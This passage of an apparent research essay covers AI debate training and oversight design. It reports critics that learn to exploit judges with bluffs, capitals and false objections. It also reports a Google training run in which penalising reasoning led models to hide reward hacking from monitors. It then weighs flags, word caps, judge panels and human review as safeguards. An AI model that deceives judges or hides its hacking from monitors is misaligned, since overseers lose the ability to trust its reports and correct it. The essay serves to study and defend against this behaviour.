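Another of the team's experiments may explain why such habits spread to every question. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver's mathematical skill carried over poorly to new problems, but its ability to convince the judge carried over more easily. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

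Training also made the critic less likely to concede that a solution was right, which it did frequently at first but rarely by late in training. Its usual instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while other instructions told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both led to the same fault-finding, because the critic's reward depended only on the judge's votes.

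Once a critic objects to right and wrong solutions alike, the judge can learn only from the content of its critiques, not from the fact that it objected.

Two of the published transcripts show how similar a good critique and a bad one can look. In one, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression but evaluated it at a point that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. In the other, the solver correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence, but the critic claimed to find a contradiction that did not exist. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. Both critiques are under 100 words long and claim a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase copied from the critic's instructions. The judge could not have used length or confidence to decide which critique to believe.

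The most heated exchanges took place in front of a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, with bold type and capitals, and easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply to the critique, it escalated too, adding accusatory language aimed at the critic. This fits the contest formula, in which both sides put in more effort when the judge is easier to sway. The capitals reflected the change in the judge, so an overseer would have been wrong to take them as a sign of a difficult problem.

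Yet the weakened judge was most reliable when the solver could reply to the critique, less reliable when it saw only the critique, and least reliable with no critic. The reply seems to have drawn its attention back to the mathematics. With replies, its accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge given a single critique. A rule that ended debates when both sides began pushing harder to persuade would have removed the most useful format for this judge.

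In every version, the judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language, but the weakened judge was still easily swayed. Overseers therefore may not be able to rely on telling an AI judge to disregard persuasive effort. The researchers' observations about style come from a partly automated reading of transcripts, so they indicate what kind of behaviour appeared more reliably than how much it grew.

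### What the word limit costs

Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and deducted more from the reward the further a critique or reply ran over. The limit applied only to what the judge read, so the critic's private reasoning could be any length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the critic needed restraining because it speaks second and can tailor its critique to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any critique.

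The limit may also have prevented useful explanations. A critic that has found a subtle error may not have room to show why it matters, and the judge may then miss it. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a drawback and want future procedures to allow longer exchanges. Runs with different limits reached similar accuracy, so the harm was not obvious here, but these runs used competition problems, where a critic can often refute a solution by naming one false step. In the code-review example, the reviewer may have to describe the order in which two payments read and write a record, and then show that nothing in three different files prevents it. Fifty words might be enough to state this objection but not to make it convincing.

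Limits on length did not always help. In a version with no critic, the researchers made the solver write its solution in numbered steps of limited length. Its accuracy peaked below the baseline's and then fell rapidly. The researchers speculate that following the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics.

The critic's arguments were also a poor guide to what it was capable of knowing. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train critics on solutions from a fixed model. A critic rewarded for correctly saying whether each solution was right learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent to learn from. A team with enough old code changes of known quality could use the first approach and reward an AI reviewer for accurate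 verdicts rather than for persuasion.

The DeepMind team accepts a critic with bad habits because, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain, only the solver's first answer matters once the model is in use. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer and say it may even lie, so long as the solver becomes more accurate and better aligned. This is reasonable during training, when nobody acts on the critic's words. But they also suggest sometimes running the full debate after training to catch undesirable behaviour. An overseer reading those debates would face a critic that had learned not to concede and to make its objections sound decisive.

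### Better answers from a worse judge

Another study from 2026, by Wells and colleagues, used a similar design and found that the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The solver can improve even as the verdicts get worse, because it learns from the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 per cent of right solutions and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these figures to 20 and 5 per cent. The judge now rejects four out of five right solutions, but a right solution is four times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions.

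This may be tolerable for a developer who keeps only the solver. But it would be useless to a manager who needs to know whether a particular code change is safe, because the critic would object to the change whether or not it was safe, and the judge would probably reject it.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, which could already solve most of the problems and recognise correct solutions, so they seem to have limited the length of its reasoning to leave it something to learn. In the DeepMind study, the model still had to learn to solve the problems and to find mistakes in solutions. A critic that already finds most of the real mistakes can increase its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive, which would explain why judge hacking was worse in the easier setting.

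The DeepMind team also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the problems. The two results are more similar than they first appear, because the DeepMind critic also dominated the debate until the researchers limited its length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

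A panel of varied judges might be harder to exploit, because a trick that works on one model may fail on another. Carro and colleagues, who cite a theoretical argument for this by Voudouris and colleagues, found that their own AI panels were not significantly more accurate after debate. But their debaters had not trained against any of the judges, so the experiment does not test whether variety would slow a critic that was learning to exploit them. Training against an AI judge also does not necessarily teach a critic to fool people. A human engineer might find a critique in capital letters less convincing, though the critic could probably learn a different style if it were rewarded based on engineers' verdicts.

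### Penalising what a model writes

If training on verdicts inflates persuasive effort, developers could penalise that effort during training, as the word limit penalised length. But such a penalty can go wrong when overseers also want to use the penalised behaviour as a sign of trouble, as a training accident at Google shows.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training pressure applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

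A rough calculation shows how misleading the words had become. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks for a given amount of work, about 11 of them silent. If hacks increased in line with the suspicious features, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it would have risen by a quarter.

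In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the decline in the first run was probably due to the pressure rather than to further training alone.

Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that the strength of the optimisation pressure matters. *CoT Monitoring* reports that including a monitor of the model's reasoning in the reward can produce more capable and better aligned agents when optimisation is light. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that the same research shows that, with enough optimisation pressure, models learn to hide their intentions. A penalty could therefore look successful in a short trial and fail in a longer training run.

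The comparison with persuasive effort holds only in part. A model can take a shortcut just as easily without mentioning it, but a debater that writes less usually loses some of its influence over the judge, because it persuades through what it writes. Penalising length can therefore protect a judge, as it did in the DeepMind study.

But penalizing effort doesn't make a question less contested or a speaker less doubtful. If long replies had been a useful sign of either, they would become rarer while the disagreement or doubt remained, much as the talk of hacking did at Google. The loss would also be harder to notice. Google could inspect the solutions for signs of hacking, but finding out whether a judgment is contested means asking several competent judges, which is the work a flag was meant to avoid.

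### Flagging without punishing

The effect of a flag on a model in training depends on when the model receives its reward, even if the flag only sends a decision for checking and carries no penalty. Suppose a speaker wins 80 per cent of the time with long replies and 60 per cent with short ones, whether or not it is right. Each win is worth one point, and the overseer flags every long reply. The table compares the speaker's expected reward if developers deduct 0.3 points for a flag, and if the flag instead leads to a check that overturns half of the wins for wrong claims and none for right ones.

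| Treatment of long replies | Right claim, long reply | Wrong claim, long reply | Any claim, short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Flag with a penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Flag and check before the reward | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Flag and check that never affect the reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With the penalty, short replies are always the better choice, so the speaker stops triggering the flag. The overseer then learns nothing from the flag, although wrong claims still win 60 per cent of the time.

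If the check comes before the reward, a speaker should learn to write at length when its claim is right and briefly when it is wrong. This assumes that the model can tell whether its claim is right, as the DeepMind critic could to some extent after researchers trained it to. The check has some value as a deterrent, because it reduces how often wrong claims win from 80 per cent to 60 per cent. But the flag now marks the sound claims, so an overseer who treated it as a warning would distrust them.

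If neither the flag nor the check affects the reward, training gives the speaker no incentive to avoid being flagged. Flagging then doesn't make effort less informative about disagreement, but training on verdicts may already have removed most of that information. In this example, the speaker would probably write long replies in every case, so the overseer would check everything.

Developers can also select for models that avoid the flag even if the flag isn't part of the reward. Training ten versions of a model and releasing the one that triggers the fewest flags does this, though much more weakly than thousands of training steps would.

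A company that buys its AI from a supplier may not control how the AI is trained. In the code-review example, the supplier might train later versions on whether customers approved the AI's changes within a day. If the flag delayed a change past a day by sending it to a second engineer, that change would count as a failure, even if the engineer found nothing wrong with it. Training would then penalize the AI for being flagged, though nobody at either company had decided that it should.

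## How a flag on persuasive effort could be designed

A team that keeps its flag out of the AI's training still has to decide what the flag should measure and what should happen when it is raised. The team also needs a reason to prefer a flag to simpler ways of handling persuasive effort.

### Five rules for the same reply

In the code-review example, the AI answers an objection with a message three times as long as its first. The table lists five ways a procedure could treat that reply.

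| Rule | Treatment of the long reply | What the rule assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The AI gains if the reply convinces the judge | Better arguing helps the side with the truth more | Speakers argue harder about easy questions too |
| Ignore | Another model rewrites both sides at equal length and in a neutral style | Rewriting loses nothing important | The rewrite may drop the decisive detail |
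| Cap | The AI has to make its case in, say, 150 words | The important point is short | Subtle explanations may not fit |
| Penalise | The AI loses some of its reward | Effort is usually a bad sign | Speakers learn to hide the effort |
| Flag | Someone checks the change again | Effort is more common in contested decisions | Many of the extra reviews are unnecessary |

The case for rewarding persuasion is strongest when an opponent can reply and both sides write the same amount, as in Khan and colleagues' story debates. Without an opponent, more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate.

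The evidence for evening out length and style is more indirect. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches, verdicts moved towards that side even though the culprit stayed the same, so removing such differences might move them back. A simpler option is to ask the AI for neutral, academic replies from the start, as Walsh recommends. The arguments could also be left as they are, with judges assessing the evidence, the logic and the answers to counterarguments before giving a verdict, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Similar checklists have made verdicts more consistent between judges, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the idea needs testing in AI debate.

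A cap has the best direct evidence, since a word limit kept Kenton and colleagues' training stable. Zhang and colleagues' scheme is stricter, because a single message over the limit ends the review and the claim fails. A penalty is the hardest rule to defend, because it can remove the effort without resolving the disagreement behind it.

A team could combine some of these rules by showing the judge a short, neutral version of each argument and keeping the original to measure effort. The word count stays informative because the limit applies to what the judge reads, not to what the AI may write.

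### What the flag would count

A flag could use three counts for each message: words, new pieces of evidence, and terms that express certainty or emotion. A new piece of evidence is a checkable factual claim that the speaker has not already made. The evidence count should get the most weight, because persuasion was more closely related to the number of factual claims than to the number of words in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The team should count certainty and emotion terms per 100 words and keep the three counts separate.

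The baseline should come from the same AI in similar situations. A reply to an objection is normally longer than an opening message, so the team should compare it with the AI's earlier replies to objections about changes of similar size. The team should rebuild this baseline whenever the supplier updates the model, because training can change how much a model writes.

Once a speaker has sent two messages, escalation is usually a better measure than level, because both messages concern the same change and the size of the task affects them about equally. But escalation misses an AI that argues at full strength from the start. For opening messages, the team has to use the level.

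Suppose the AI's first message has 80 words and two pieces of evidence, and its reply to an objection has 240 words and six pieces, four of them new. The team has records of 100 earlier replies to objections and flags any reply whose growth puts it in the top 28. This reply gets a flag if only six of the earlier ones at least tripled in length, but if 40 did, tripling is ordinary for this AI and the length should not trigger a flag.

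### What should follow

The easiest response is to show the judge a warning, but the evidence that warnings work is mixed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 experiment with 2,610 people, participants asked an AI for advice about conflicts with other people. Some saw a permanent banner, one version of which warned that the AI was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The banners changed what people thought of the AI but did not reduce its influence on them.

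*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reported a similar result for labels that only identified the speaker as an AI. A chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, although nearly everyone remembered the label. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade did reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that named the side the AI was told to argue for. An overseer can give this kind of warning whenever a debater has an assigned side. A flag on effort cannot provide that information, because a long reply does not reveal the speaker's instructions.

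A flag should therefore lead to action. If the dispute is factual, the best response is to check the facts outside the conversation, as Walsh also advises. In the code-review example, an engineer could run a test in which two customers pay at once.

When no test can settle the question, a second judge can decide it independently, ideally before seeing the first verdict or the AI's long reply. One extra opinion has limited value because two judges will agree half the time even on an evenly balanced question.

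The team could also ask for the strongest opposing point, but who supplies it may matter. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, describes an experiment in which people discussed by computer how much compensation to award for an injury. One apparent member of the group argued for a much higher sum than the others. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. Although the arguments were identical, people facing a real dissenter thought about both sides, while those facing a devil's advocate came up with more reasons to keep their original view.

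The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), used a management problem. Participants thought of more solutions when they faced a real dissenter than a devil's advocate, even one they knew believed the assigned position.

Neither experiment measured whether people reached the right answer. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, while Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the research mixed. A team could reasonably ask someone who really disagrees to argue against the change. If it can't find anyone, the person about to approve the change could write the case against it. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* describes investors who choose a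 stock, then spend several days writing about why buying it would be a mistake. A hurried paragraph about a code change might not have the same effect.

### When 280 reviews are worthwhile

With the invented rates used earlier, 200 of 1,000 decisions are contested. The flag catches 120 of them, misses 80 and raises 160 false alarms, so the team has 280 decisions to review. Choosing 280 decisions at random would catch only 56 contested ones.

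Suppose each review takes half an hour. The 280 reviews then take 140 hours, or 70 minutes for each contested decision they catch. Reviewing the other 720 decisions would catch 80 more, at four and a half hours each. The flag therefore helps only if catching a contested decision is worth between 70 minutes and four and a half hours of staff time. If it is worth less, the team should not use the flag, and if it is worth more, the team should review everything.

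This range narrows considerably if the speaker has learned to argue hard about nearly everything. At the earlier rates for such a speaker, the team would review 860 decisions and catch 180 contested ones. The flag would then be useful only if catching one were worth between about two hours 23 minutes and three and a half hours.

Catching a contested decision does not necessarily improve it. If review improves one in ten of the contested decisions that the flag catches, 280 reviews improve 12 decisions, and each improvement takes nearly 12 hours of review. That could be worthwhile for software that might lose customers' money, but it would be far too long for spelling corrections. The team could therefore use the flag only for changes to the payments system.

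### Asking judges directly

The main alternative to a flag is to measure disagreement directly. Suppose two more people voted privately on each of the 1,000 decisions. If opinion were evenly divided on every contested question, the three votes would split on 75 per cent of those questions, so 2,000 extra votes would reveal 150 disagreements. If the two people voted only on flagged decisions, 560 extra votes would reveal about 90 disagreements, which is about six votes per disagreement instead of 13. With human judges, a flag may therefore be most useful for deciding where to collect votes.

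People should vote before they discuss. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied how initial preferences affect a discussion by asking groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. In some groups, all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, while in others they disagreed.

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available information instead of 54 per cent. They also made better decisions. Only 7 per cent of the groups that agreed chose the best candidate, compared with 26 per cent of the groups that disagreed and in which nobody was right at first, and 62 per cent of those that disagreed and in which one member was right.

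This is good experimental evidence that disagreement makes people discuss a question more. But the groups that most needed a second look were those that agreed and talked least. One of them exchanged no information and chose everyone's favourite. Neither a vote nor a flag on high effort would have identified these groups. All 19 groups whose members had the full information chose correctly, so the question was easy with enough information.

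Votes from AI judges are cheaper but less independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 votes, and that changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the training seed did not remove their shared errors.

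Asking one model repeatedly has a similar weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement among a model's own answers was generally a positive but weak sign that they were correct. The most consistent model showed high agreement in 77 per cent of its results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 48 per cent of those high-agreement results were wrong. Althoubi found that reasoning could make such errors harder to notice, because models that reasoned first produced only 43 to 65 per cent as many different answers to open-ended questions.

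An overseer can also compare two models without asking either one repeatedly. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how unlikely one model's answer is, based on the probabilities a second model assigns to its words. The second model does not have to write anything, and nobody has to supply the right answer. This may take little more work than counting words, and it is closer to what the overseer wants to know. The case for a flag on effort is stronger when the alternative is asking busy people.

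### Ambiguity and disagreement

A split vote does not show why judges differ. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes a procedure that separates two possible reasons, ambiguity and disagreement. Each person marks a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity, or how unsure individuals are. Disagreement is measured by how little the ranges overlap compared with what chance would produce for ranges of that width.

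Suppose two reviewers rate the risk of the payments change from 0 to 100. One marks 0 to 40 and the other 10 to 50. Both ranges are wide, so the reviewers are unsure, but they largely agree, because each range covers 75 per cent of the other, compared with the 40 per cent expected by chance. A test result might help both. If instead one marks 0 to 10 and the other 40 to 50, each is fairly sure and the ranges do not overlap. They may need to discuss how much risk is acceptable.

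Chen and Zhang's procedure adds context to ambiguous items. For disputed items, small groups discuss them and write a guideline for future raters. The researchers tested both remedies on 50 word pairs rated for similarity and 50 online comments rated for toxicity. In the most ambiguous tenth of each set, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4 per cent for word pairs and 25.7 per cent for comments. In the most disputed tenth, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2 and 11.2 per cent respectively.

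A tenth of 50 items is only five, and extreme scores often fall when measured again. Still, the remedy meant for the other problem did not produce a significant drop, so matching the remedy to the problem probably helped. Applying the guidelines to every item had no significant effect. A simulation that chose a remedy for each of the most uncertain items reduced average uncertainty across the whole set, but not significantly.

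The team cannot tell ambiguity from disagreement by persuasive effort alone, since an AI might write a long reply in either case. After a flag, a second judge could mark a range, which would help the team decide whether to run another test or hold a discussion.

### Finding the point in dispute

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a method in which two AI advisers who disagree try to find the right answer together instead of debating. In each turn, both models identify the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, then keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict.

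The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which two models had independently given different answers, one of them right. Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent after a debate, an average gain of 12.9 percentage points. Reading only the two models' separate arguments gave an accuracy of 57.0 per cent, so more than half of the gain did not require collaboration. Always following the more accurate model in each pair would have given about 64.6 per cent, though an overseer may not know which model that is.

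The gain also depended on the models. It was 21.3 points for one pair of advisers and 4.3 for the other, and stronger judges did slightly better with debate. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the advisers' joint answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it provided almost no protection when they agreed on something false. The researchers also assume that the advisers reason honestly, which an overseer may be unable to confirm.

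Naming the crux could still be a useful response to a flag. The AI and the reviewer in the code-review example might agree that their disagreement depends on whether the program locks a customer's record before reading the balance. An engineer can check that without weighing six pieces of evidence.

Zhang and colleagues work out how many such checks would justify accepting a claim. Each passed check multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by

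1 / (1 − c(1 − q)).

Here q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c is a lower limit on the chance that the person does the check correctly. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim.

For the conference schedule with ten requirements, q is 0.9. If the organiser does each check correctly 90 per cent of the time and δ is 0.05, the schedule must pass 32 checks to be accepted. With 100 requirements, it must pass more than 300. Longer reviews also give a sound schedule more chances to fail through human error. Even if the AI answers perfectly, a sound schedule is guaranteed only about a 3 per cent chance of passing all 32 checks, though its actual chance could be much higher.

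The scheme has not been tested with human reviewers, and its guarantees do not cover contested judgments. In simulations without the formal checks, a Claude Haiku 4.5 verifier accepted deliberately wrong answers to GPQA questions in 6 to 9 per cent of runs.

### Honest dissenters and quiet persuaders

A flag could burden honest dissenters, who often have the most to explain. In Nemeth's account, people reconsider their views when a dissenter believes in a position and defends it persistently, and this can improve their thinking even if the dissenter is wrong. According to Before the Meeting, a newsletter about group discussions, the whole group benefits from dissent, but the dissenter becomes disliked. If flags added to that disadvantage, fewer people might speak up.

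The team can avoid much of this by counting only the effort of whoever recommends going ahead. In the code-review example, only the AI's messages would count. The team loses little by leaving out the reviewer's messages, because the reviewer's disagreement is already on the record. This rule also stops an objector from delaying a change just by writing at length. If an AI warns against a change that its human colleagues want, its warnings should not count.

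Quiet persuasion is harder to detect. Counting factual claims might catch a calm stream of evidence, but not a small concession that wins the reviewer's trust or a true statement that doesn't mention the missing test. The team could record the reviewer's opinion before and after the AI replies, which would show a change of mind however mild the reply was. It could also review a random 5 per cent of the unflagged decisions to estimate, over time, how much the flag misses. With the invented rates, this means 36 reviews for every 1,000 decisions, about four of them contested.

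Another objection is that some truths take a long time to explain. It helps to compare the AI's reply with its own replies about similar changes, because the baseline for a complicated change will be longer. The AI should also be free to attach as much supporting material as it needs, with a short summary for the judge. A few unusually complex changes will still trigger the flag, but a second look at those may be worthwhile.

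Reviewers may also treat a flag as a verdict against the speaker. The experiment with sycophancy warnings suggests that a visible label could damage an AI's reputation without making its arguments less influential. The team could hide the flag from the first judge and put flagged and randomly chosen changes in the same queue for the second engineer. The engineer could still guess that a given change was flagged, since 280 of the 316 changes in the queue would be. An even mix would require 280 random reviews.

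An easier precaution is to compare engineers' decisions with what happens later. If engineers often reject flagged changes that later tests show to be sound, but seldom reject sound unflagged ones, they are probably treating the flag as evidence against the AI.
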